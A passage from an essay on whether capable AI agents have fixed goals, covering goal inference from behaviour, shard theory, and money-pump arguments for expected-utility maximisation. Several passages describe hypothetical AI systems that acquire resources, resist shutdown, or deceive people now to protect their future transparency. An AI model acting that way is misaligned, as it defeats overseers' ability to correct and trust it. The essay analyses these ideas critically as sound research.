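These problems come with their hypotheses already supplied, namely that the conjecture is true or that it is false. The system has to prove one or the other (a few conjectures may be impossible to settle from the usual axioms), and there is no limit to the number of arguments it could try. Success is therefore good evidence that it can generate options, but weaker evidence that it can think of a hypothesis nobody gave it. The search is also easier than most because Lean reliably checks whether a finished proof works, while the gardener has no such check on her ideas about her leaves.

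A correct proof may contain no new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes a case from August 2026, in which Astra showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, can't be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, but a mathematician who co-wrote the 2019 paper still called the result creative.

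Combining old ideas can be a real achievement, and human mathematicians do it all the time. Long proofs are also hard to find without forming some new ideas, since the system or its user had to formulate each intermediate statement. Leech and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's October proofs includes a new sieve, a method for counting numbers such as primes, although the proof's main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible.

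One of the five problems Astra solved shows how hard it can be to tell what is new. Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of 2 (1, 2, 4 and 8) work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. He conjectured that for n numbers, the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this with a construction based on matrices. When Bloom studied the proof, he found it more natural to describe it using lattices, which are regular grids of points.

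Choosing the right concepts can be most of the work of proving a theorem. The mathematician Bessis (2026) says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Better evidence that a system can form new concepts would be a definition that it introduced unprompted and that mathematicians then found useful for problems the system had never seen.

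## Whether limited agents have fixed goals

A system that works on one of Erdős's problems gets its goal from whoever set the problem, but most agents have no stated goal, so an observer has to infer what they want from what they do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to infer an ideal agent's utilities from its choices. A limited agent's choices also reflect its mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from its goals. Some philosophers and AI researchers deny that such agents pursue fixed goals.

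### Interpreting an inconsistent agent

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that we work out what someone believes and wants by assuming she is largely rational. If a woman runs towards a bus stop as a bus approaches, we suppose she wants to catch the bus and thinks she can, because this makes sense of her running. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies Dennett's view to a bear, which hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict how bears will respond to a changing climate, whatever goes on in their heads.

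It is harder to interpret someone whose choices are inconsistent. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz imagines a diner who is choosing between eggplant and Xi'an noodles and leans slightly towards the eggplant. The diner then sees that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. Many experiments have found this pattern. It looks irrational, because a dish the diner won't order shouldn't affect her choice between the other two.

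Aronowitz compares two interpretations, which she adapts from existing models. On the first, the diner has always liked Xi'an noodles best but has only unreliable access to her own preferences. Seeing that the noodles are clearly better than another dish gives her a hint of how much she likes them. On the second, her preferences are just her dispositions to judge dishes one way or another as she thinks about them, and she has no hidden ranking.

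| | Hidden ranking | Dispositions only |
|---|---|---|
| Do her preferences keep a fixed order? | yes | no |
| Does she choose as well as her information allows? | yes | no |
| Do her choices always reflect her preferences? | no | yes |

The difference matters to a friend ordering for her from the two-dish menu, who should choose the noodles on the first interpretation and the eggplant on the second. But both interpretations use the same mathematics and predict the same choices. Aronowitz doubts that a brain scan could decide between them, since decision theory doesn't specify what a stored preference would look like. Simplicity helps only when choices are very consistent, which a hidden ranking explains well, or very erratic, which it explains poorly. People's choices are somewhere in between. However, Aronowitz adjusted the two models to make them mathematically identical, so the rival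 theories that psychologists actually propose may be easier to test.

Language models are harder to interpret than diners. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with a dog. We know that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it believes that someone is watching the food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. A model that only converses also takes few actions besides making statements, so if it contradicts itself, we can't use its other behaviour to tell which statement it believes.

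Models that act in an environment provide more evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model in a simple grid world where the researchers know the best action in every position. They estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its own reports, and its preferences from its behaviour. They need both kinds of evidence because an agent with false beliefs can behave much like one that fails to act on true beliefs.

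### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee every morning. We can explain this with a reward for each drink and a way of choosing between them, which AI researchers call a planner.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | choose the drink with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | choose the drink with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | choose tea, whatever the rewards |

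All three rows fit every choice Ann has made and predict that she will choose tea tomorrow. But someone who wanted to give her what she values would bring her tea if the first row were right and coffee if the second were. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces the first from the second. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

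Choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program can turn the first row into the second just by reversing the sign of the rewards and replacing "higher" with "lower", which adds little to its length. The same changes work on even the most detailed account of a person's goals and biases.

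Simplicity also favours explanations that leave out mistakes. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ann's behaviour. An explanation needs almost nothing more than this if it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and treats her as perfectly rational. A realistic explanation would also have to identify her mistakes and their size. For example, it might have to explain why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires a lot of extra information, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that expressed the realistic explanation in a single symbol.

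Asking Ann doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. A perverse Ann who always chose what she valued least would also tell us that she preferred tea. Appealing to evolution doesn't help either, because both versions of Ann act alike and would survive equally well. Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about likely goals and likely mistakes, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

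Davidson and Dennett's assumption of rationality is one of these. It rules out the perverse Ann, but an interpreter who assumed perfect rationality would conclude that Ann never makes a mistake. To learn what she wants, we have to assume that she is mostly rational and have some idea of how she goes wrong.

Researchers can make such assumptions explicit and test their predictions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its errors in planning and choosing. On most measures, this method did better than one that assumed near-perfect planning. The preferences that models expressed in separate tests did not consistently account for their behaviour in strategic situations. These results are a good reason to include errors when predicting what a model will do. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann,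 because an explanation that reversed every reward and every choice rule would have predicted the behaviour equally well.

### When the goal is known

A perfectly rational agent's past behaviour may not reveal what it will do in new circumstances, even if we know its goal. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment works. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

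| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, if the AI has the first model of the world | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, if the AI has the second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that happened to the original patients. The models agree about the two-fifths of those patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. They disagree about how the other three-fifths would respond to the treatments if the drug changed their blood pressure, which nobody has observed. An observer who has watched the AI choose B for the original patients therefore can't tell whether it will choose A or B for the new ones.

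Observers can still learn something from behaviour. In this example, the AI must believe that B's advantage among the new patients is between −40 and +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues show that observing the AI in more environments can narrow such a range, sometimes enough to rule out a choice. But if the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any choice. Observers also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

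Relaxing the assumptions about the AI makes prediction harder. If the AI ignores small differences between treatments, observers can rule out fewer choices. It may also have learned to pursue something that only roughly matches recovery. If at least 90% of patients who recover also count as successes by the AI's own measure, the range for B's advantage widens to between −64 and +82 points. If observers don't know how the two measures are related, past behaviour doesn't help them predict which treatment the AI will prefer.

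### Agents that keep to their plans

These results treat the agent as having a goal that an observer may fail to identify. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that describing people requires intentions as well as goals and beliefs. For example, someone who has decided to spend August in Lisbon stops comparing it with other destinations, works out how to get there, and reconsiders only if something unusual happens.

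Sticking to a plan saves a limited agent a lot of deliberation. Suppose an agent has planned a holiday. Reconsidering it would use time and effort worth 1 unit of utility, and has a 5% chance of turning up a plan that is better by 10 units. The average gain is only 0.5 units, so she should stick to her plan. If the airline cancels her flight, the chance of finding a better plan might rise to 50%, and she should reconsider.

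An unlimited agent would not need plans for this purpose. It could reconsider at every moment without losing time or effort, and if its preferences stayed the same, it would change course only when it learned something that made another course better. Plans also help people coordinate, but an unlimited agent could often coordinate without being reluctant to reconsider. If it tells a friend which of two equally good cafés it will go to, the friend will go there, which gives the agent a reason to go there too.

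Even an unlimited agent would benefit from commitments when it will later have a reason to break them. Suppose a farmer's neighbour will help with her harvest today only if he expects her to help with his tomorrow, when she will have nothing more to gain. A farmer who always does what is best for her at the time won't help him tomorrow, and if he knows this, he won't help her today. She would do better if she could bind herself in advance to helping him. So limited agents need plans mainly because thinking takes time and effort, but in some situations they would still need them even with more computing power.

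### Different designs for different circumstances

Millgram, who denies that most people have a utility function to maximise, also thinks there is no ideal design for an agent. He understands agency as the ability to stick to a mission despite obstacles and apparently good reasons to give up. Planning supports this ability when life is fairly stable. But it doesn't help people so poor that small unexpected expenses keep upsetting their plans, or people in a failed state.

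Other designs have their own weaknesses. An agent driven by fixed desires can be left with nothing to do, like a social climber whose only ambition is to rise among the nobility when a revolution abolishes it. An agent guided by feedback does more of whatever makes things feel better. It could find new ambitions after the revolution, but it is vulnerable to addictive drugs, which act directly on the feedback. Millgram's argument against ideal agency runs roughly as follows:

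1. An ideal agent would stick to its mission in every environment.
2. No single design makes this possible.
3. So an ideal agent would have to keep changing its design as its environment changed.
4. What gives an agent a stake in its mission depends on its design.
5. We have no general account of how an agent could keep the same stake, and so the same mission, through endless changes of design.
6. So we have no clear idea of an ideal agent and shouldn't use one to understand real agents.

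People sometimes change designs successfully. A researcher who becomes a dean may go from exploring questions tentatively to pursuing measurable targets, while still trying to advance her subject. Millgram accepts such cases, but he objects to the idea of an agent that could do this in any circumstances, including ones nobody can anticipate.

A rescue robot that switches designs is a stronger objection to the fourth step. Suppose it can pursue goals, follow plans or respond to feedback, and a controller selects whichever method is most likely to save lives. The controller keeps the same mission, so the robot still has a stake in it after every switch. Millgram could answer that the controller is itself a design and will fail somewhere, for example where it can't tell which method will work. This answer is convincing for any robot we could build, since its controller would have limited knowledge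 and computing power.

Millgram's argument is less convincing for the ideal agent of decision theory. The social climber is stuck because she has only one desire, whereas an agent with a complete ranking of outcomes would still prefer some of the remaining possibilities to others. Decision theory also doesn't require its ideal agent to stick to a mission, because the agent should give one up whenever something else has a higher expected utility. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one design suits every limited agent, but it doesn't show that the idea of an expected-utility maximiser is unclear.

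### Practices with their own standards

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. A goal, in his sense, is roughly an outcome we can value separately from the actions that bring it about. He thinks people instead take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of good action. His slogan is "promote x x-ingly", which means, for example, that a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well.

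Grietzer draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao observes that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds, and that what counts as good work in a field depends on the field's current state. A mathematician's standards therefore develop as she and others do mathematics. Unlike someone trying to earn a million pounds, she can't write down in advance the outcome she is trying to produce.

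A mathematician's work usually promotes good mathematics most when the work is itself good mathematics, but Grietzer describes an exception. A billionaire promises to give $100 billion to mathematical research if the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. Lurie's donation-winning work would fund a great deal of good mathematics, even though long division is poor mathematics.

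For virtues such as kindness, Grietzer suggests a rule for cases like this. The agent scores how kind an act is and how much future kindness it can expect from itself if it performs the act, then adds the two scores. Both scores have upper limits, and the limit is lower for future kindness (say, 3 compared with 10 for the act itself).

| Act | Kindness now | Future kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
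| Very kind | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Slightly less kind, with large benefits later | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Cruel, with enormous benefits later | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent will accept a small loss of kindness now for more kindness later, but no future benefit can justify the cruel act. Grietzer thinks that AI systems should value transparency and openness to correction in this way. A system that simply maximised its own future transparency might deceive people now to stop them from making it less transparent later.

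The rule works well only if kind acts usually lead to more kindness. Grietzer believes that there are almost always very kind acts that also strongly promote kindness, but this is an empirical claim, and it may fail where cruel or dishonest people have a large advantage. The Gradient essay also leaves open exactly what belongs to a practice. Opening a program to check a proof seems to be part of doing mathematics, while taking over the Earth's resources to get more computing power does not. Grietzer relies partly on general virtues to keep an AI system from harming people outside the practice it serves. A reader commenting on Grietzer's essay objected that he doesn't explain what excellence would be for a machine, or why it should match human virtues.

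### Values that depend on the situation

According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, an agent also has no single fixed goal. In this theory, an agent's values are many separate influences on its decisions, called shards. Each shard forms through past rewards and becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. Someone might have one shard that favours sweet food and another that favours her health.

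Suppose a woman has two shards, or motivations whose strength depends on the situation. One is a liking for sweet food and the other is a concern for her health. In a bakery, the first has a strength of 3 and the second a strength of 1, so she buys a cake. At the gym, the first falls to 0 and the second rises to 2, so she signs up for a diet. There is therefore no fixed amount of health she would give up for a cake. Unlike a simple habit, a shard can also guide planning. If her liking for sweet food is active while she is choosing a route home, she may choose one that passes the bakery.

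The stale popcorn experiment is consistent with shard theory, since the habit appeared only in the cinema. But a stored response to cinemas would explain the result just as well without appealing to values. Shard theory also needs to explain what happens when someone notices that her shards conflict. She might set a rule for how much cake to eat in future, and enough such rules could make her behave much more like an agent with a fixed goal.

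### Fitting a utility function to anything

Defenders of expected utility theory can give the same reply to Bratman, Millgram, Grietzer and the shard theorists. Whatever an agent does, we can describe it as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The same method made all of Ann's choices perfectly rational. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and the method works even there. Grietzer accepts that a utility function could describe the people in his examples, but thinks it would look unnatural.

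The reply is correct, but it makes the description useless for prediction. Suppose Ann has chosen tea on ten mornings. One utility function gives the highest value to eleven teas in a row, and another to ten teas followed by a coffee. Both fit her behaviour so far, and if any function is allowed, the theory gives us no reason to prefer the first. Whatever she drinks tomorrow, we can say she was maximising utility. If we already know what she would do in every situation, we can predict her choices, but then the utility function adds nothing.

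The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that an agent can maximise a utility function without having goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from the premises that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. The comment accepts the argument but adds that it leaves out an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

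The description becomes informative again if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. Consider a robot that moves endlessly from the kitchen to the hall to the study and back to the kitchen, although it could stay in any of them. If its utility depends only on which room it is in at each moment, it can be maximising utility only if all three rooms have equal utility. So if we know it prefers the kitchen, we can predict that it will stay there, and we will be wrong if it moves on. However, the restriction also rules out some things that people care about. Someone who keeps a promise cares about what happened earlier, and Grietzer's mathematician cares about how a result was reached as well as whether anyone has it.

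Another approach is to pick a utility function and measure how well it predicts behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes such a measure, which allows for agents of any level of competence. Suppose a mouse can turn left towards some cheese or right towards an empty corner. If it always turns left, the goal of getting the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two directions. If it turns left nine times in ten, the goal scores about 0.53 bits. If it turns left half the time, the goal scores 0, because the goal predicts the mouse's choice no better than guessing.

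A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1 bit, since the same function would predict its behaviour perfectly if the mouse were assumed to minimise it. The measure therefore leaves Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved. But it can show that a proposed goal explains little, which is impossible with an unrestricted utility function. If the traveller keeps to her Lisbon plan after hearing of a slightly better destination, the goal of having the best possible holiday will predict her behaviour less well than a description that includes her plan.

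## Whether avoiding exploitation makes an agent maximise expected utility

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the fact that one fits an agent doesn't tell us what the agent will do. A more ambitious argument for treating capable agents as maximisers starts from what agents lose when their preferences conflict. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another one that was better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. The argument runs as follows:

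1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
2. Any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situations.
3. So sufficiently capable agents act as expected-utility maximisers.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have made this argument first, in 2007. He claimed that a system must either act as if it maximised expected utility or be vulnerable to losing resources without benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). People who accept the argument often also predict that advanced AI systems will acquire resources and resist being shut down.

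In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead would save two more people and leave him with $900,000. If he never wastes money in this way, his choices will fit a roughly constant price for a life, even if he has never thought of one. This administrator already ranks every outcome by the number of people saved, and the argument is harder to make for an agent that starts without such a ranking.

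### Paying to go round in circles

The clearest dominated strategy is to pay for something one could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) borrows a 1955 example in which a dean offers a professor three contracts. She prefers being an associate professor to being an assistant professor, and being a full professor to being an associate professor, because each promotion brings more prestige for only slightly less pay. But she prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, because it pays much more. The dean charges her a $20 bribe for each exchange.

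| Step | Contract she now holds | Salary | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | full professor | $5,000 | $0 |
| First exchange | assistant professor | $6,000 | $20 |
| Second exchange | associate professor | $5,500 | $40 |
| Third exchange | full professor | $5,000 | $60 |

She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers. The scheme works only if she doesn't foresee the later offers. If she does, she will realise that taking the associate professorship would lead her to buy back the full professorship. She prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so she stops after the first exchange, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

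*Money-Pump Arguments* also includes a version that works against someone with foresight. Suppose the professor holds the full professorship and knows that the dean will make these offers in order:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and he will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can have the associate professorship for free.
3. If she refuses that too, she can have the assistant professorship for free or keep the full one.

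At the last step, she would take the assistant professorship. So at the second step, she would be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and would take the associate one. At the first step, she therefore chooses between paying $20 for the full professorship and ending up with the associate one. She pays, although she could have kept her contract for free by refusing everything. To avoid paying, she would have to act against one of her preferences at some step.

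An agent with cyclic preferences can waste resources even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

Avoiding cycles isn't enough to make an agent maximise expected utility, because its preferences must also satisfy the other axioms. Yudkowsky gives a similar argument for independence, based on a version of Allais's gambles. In his example, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch determines which prize she plays for, and a coin toss determines whether she plays at all. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set the switch to the larger prize. If the coin lets her play, she pays another penny to set it back.

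She could avoid this loss by foreseeing the second payment and refusing to make the first. Gustafsson has an argument for independence that allows for foresight, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

### Options an agent cannot rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the argument fails on completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the initials EJT, he imagines someone who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither with the dollar added, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

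Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so she may swap them for it. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she may then swap the album for the egg. She now has the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what she started with.

Unlike the professor, she can avoid this loss without acting against any of her preferences. Thornley's rule is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. When she took the album, she turned down the egg and the dollar. The egg alone is worse than that, so the rule requires her to keep the album. She can do so without sacrifice because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

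Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences if these are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if at least one outcome available there is no worse than anything it is giving up. The rule allows that outcome, and the agent cannot prefer a forbidden outcome to it. Any forbidden outcome is worse than something the agent gave up. If the agent preferred the forbidden outcome to the allowed one, then by transitivity the allowed outcome would also be worse than what the agent gave up, and the rule would have forbidden it.

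The rule works less well without these conditions. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. The rule would forbid the first exchange, because B is worse than A, which the agent turned down, but the agent would then have to keep C even though it prefers B. An agent that foresaw the offers would choose A at the start. However, Thornley wrote in reply to a reader that he had become less convinced that we should assume such foresight when predicting how advanced AI will behave. The case for expecting transitive preferences is therefore stronger than the case for expecting complete ones.

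Another reader found a problem with the rule itself. Suppose someone turns down $50 for a 90% chance of $100, and wins nothing. If she is then offered $40, the rule requires her to refuse it, because $40 is worse than the $50 she turned down. Thornley agreed that this was wrong, and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

### What the theorems prove

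Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite as proof shows that every agent either maximises expected utility or is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Savage's | preferences that satisfy the axioms fit expected utility | it isn't about dominated strategies |
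| Dutch book arguments | incoherent probabilities expose an agent to certain losses | they put no limits on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | it isn't about preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

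Yudkowsky believes the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald. The theorem connects maximising expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note that his own examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

Several readers objected to Thornley's title, saying that the theorems are obviously about coherence and that every theorem depends on assumptions. Thornley replied that people can use "coherence" however they like, but that the premise is still false. His reply seems right, because a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't be a reason to expect capable agents to have them.

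A better objection is that an agent following Thornley's rule will eventually look like one with complete preferences. Once the woman has chosen the album over the egg and a dollar, she will always act as if the album were better than the egg alone. Thornley accepts that a wide enough variety of past choices would have this effect, but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen. The resulting ranking would also depend on the order in which she encountered the options, so we couldn't work it out from her original preferences.

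Many utility functions can fit the preferences of an agent with gaps, as with the job-seeker who couldn't weigh salary against climate. If the other axioms hold, we can treat the agent as preferring one option to another only if every one of these functions ranks it higher. Suppose the album is worth $1,000 more than the egg on one function and $1,000 less on another. Both functions rank the egg and a dollar above the egg alone, but the extra dollar is too little to change how either ranks the egg against the album.

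### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson accepts that the woman in Thornley's example could stop at the album, so he designed another series of offers to show that incomplete preferences can force an agent to pay. Suppose she owns the egg and $2, and can't rank any of the packages containing the egg against any of those containing the album. She knows that she will get these offers:

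1. She can take the egg and $1, which ends the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can take the egg alone, which ends the offers.
3. If she refuses again, she can take the album and $1, which ends the offers.
4. If she refuses a third time, she can take the album alone or keep the egg and $2.

At the last step, she might choose either option. So refusing at the third step might leave her with the album alone and can't get her anything she prefers to the album and $1. Gustafsson thinks caution therefore requires her to accept. At the second step, she might take the egg alone or go on to get the album and $1. So refusing at the first step might leave her with the egg alone and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg and $1. Caution again requires her to accept. She ends up with the egg and $1, although she could have kept the egg and $2 by refusing everything.

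Gustafsson's argument relies on ten assumptions. One is that if a rational person makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. Another is that if a small loss on one side of a gap doesn't close it, some small loss on the other side won't close it either. The most important assumption here is that what it is rational for an agent to choose depends only on the options it can still reach.

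Thornley's rule conflicts with this assumption because it makes choices depend on options the agent has already turned down. A woman who follows it won't take the egg alone after refusing the egg and $1, and won't take the album alone after refusing the album and $1. If she refuses the first offer, she can end up only with the album and $1 or the egg and $2. The egg and $2 is better than the egg and $1, and the album and $1 is no worse, so if she is cautious, she will now refuse.

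Gustafsson replies that the options she turned down are like sunk costs. By the last step, she can no longer have the album and $1, so he sees nothing irrational in taking the album alone. But even if he is right and rationality doesn't require her to follow the rule, that gives her no reason to break it. Thornley's position is therefore stronger as a prediction about AI systems, because a capable system could adopt the rule to avoid losses whether or not rationality requires it.

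### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for completeness but, like Thornley, rejects the overall argument. He argues that AI systems roughly as capable as people don't need to maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. He also doubts that they will avoid exploitation entirely, and thinks that knowing they were maximisers wouldn't by itself help us predict their behaviour.

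Bales's objection to the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility concerns the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. Gustafsson concedes that this isn't quite a money pump, since the agent gets something it wants for its penny. An AI system that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave like this. But a swindler who asked it for £100 to prevent such suffering might fail, because the system could consider whether he was lying and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using a model that doesn't need it.

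Bales points out, in discussing whether AI systems will avoid exploitation, that successful institutions don't always do so. Suppose three board members rank plans X, Y and Z from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many companies use majority voting anyway, despite strong competition. This is weak evidence about AI, because a board has to share power among its members as well as make good decisions.

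In a stronger argument, Bales compares the benefits and drawbacks of being immune to money pumps. Inconsistent preferences help an exploiter only if he knows about them and can supply the goods involved. He could also lie, make threats or use better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these. The effort needed to make a system's preferences coherent might be better used to improve, say, its understanding of financial markets.

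An AI system that designs its own successor might not want to remove its inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and removes the cycle by making its successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the designer considers worse.

Even if an AI system does maximise expected utility, we can't predict its behaviour without knowing something about its utility function. Suppose a system values every chess game it wins equally, with no limit on how many it wins or when. We would expect it to want more computers and to avoid being shut down, since both would help it win more games. We would have much less reason to expect this of a system that cared only about winning its current game. These predictions depend on the system's goal, which we can't infer from the fact that it avoids money pumps.

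### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments imply a force pushing agents towards consistent, goal-directed behaviour. This force need not make any agent fully coherent. She notes that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would do worse. Bales likewise thinks that the risk of exploitation could push AI systems to behave more like maximisers, especially in situations they are likely to meet.

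The strength of this pressure depends on how much an agent loses by being inconsistent. Someone who travels in circles around San Francisco Bay every week has a good reason to settle on where she wants to be. If her preferences were cyclic only among three cities that she would never visit, she would have almost no reason to change them. An agent can also respond to the pressure without becoming coherent. The professor could make it a rule never to bribe a dean, which would protect her money without changing her preferences among the contracts.

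### The cost of finding inconsistencies

A limited agent also has to find its inconsistencies before it can remove them. Suppose its options differ in 20 features, each either present or absent. That makes about a million options and 550 billion pairs, and each further feature roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The agent could avoid checking every pair if it had a simple method for ranking options. Gustafsson compares complete preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without having stored the answer. But the method would have to reflect what the agent cares about, and someone who can't compare the egg with the album doesn't yet have such a method. One of Thornley's readers pointed out that his rule also makes demands on limited agents, because they have to remember what they have turned down.

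A limited agent can therefore rationally remain exploitable. Suppose the professor would need $5 worth of effort to find and remove her cycle, and a dishonest dean would take $60 from her if she didn't. If she has a 1% chance of meeting such a dean, the cycle costs her 60 cents on average, and she should leave it alone. At 20%, it costs her $12, and she should remove it. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an AI system has more reason to look for such flaws. If each copy had a 1% chance of losing $60, the average total loss would be $600, and a single repair could protect them all.

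Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He adds that people may not be able to see the inconsistencies that remain in a powerful AI system, in which case it would look coherent to us. This may be a good reason to model the system as coherent when it deals with people, but it is a weaker reason when the system deals with other machines, which might find inconsistencies that people miss.

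At most, we can conclude from this argument that capable agents should be expected to stop making cycles of trades that leave them worse off when the losses are frequent, large and easy to prevent. But such an agent could still have cyclic preferences among options it rarely meets and no ranking of options it has never needed to compare, in which case no single utility function would fit all its preferences.

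## How coherent current AI systems are

Researchers have tried to measure how consistent particular AI systems are, since arguments about exploitation can't establish this. They have used "coherence" to describe whether a model's stated choices fit together, whether it acts on them, and whether it gets similar results when it repeats a task. A model can be coherent in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a language model might always say that it would rather save a forest than a museum, but write no better when its work would save the forest, and give a different answer each time someone asks it the same physics question.

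### Stated choices

The usual method is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether one set of utilities fits its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with outcomes as varied as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. If the fitted utilities of two outcomes are far apart, the model should choose the one with the higher utility almost every time, and if they are close, it should choose each about equally often. Utilities over single outcomes like these can't fit circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, although a utility function over whole histories can fit any choices.

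The models' choices fitted a utility function well, and larger models' choices fitted better. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that language models develop value systems as they get larger. However, the method makes a model pick one of two options, so it records a preference even where the model has none. A woman who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album would also pick one if she had to.

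In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models received only each investment's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A score of 1 means full compliance.

| Property | What the model has to do | Scores of the twelve models |
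|---|---|---|
| Completeness | answer with one of the letters offered | 0.76 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | prefer a higher return with lower risk | 1 for all |
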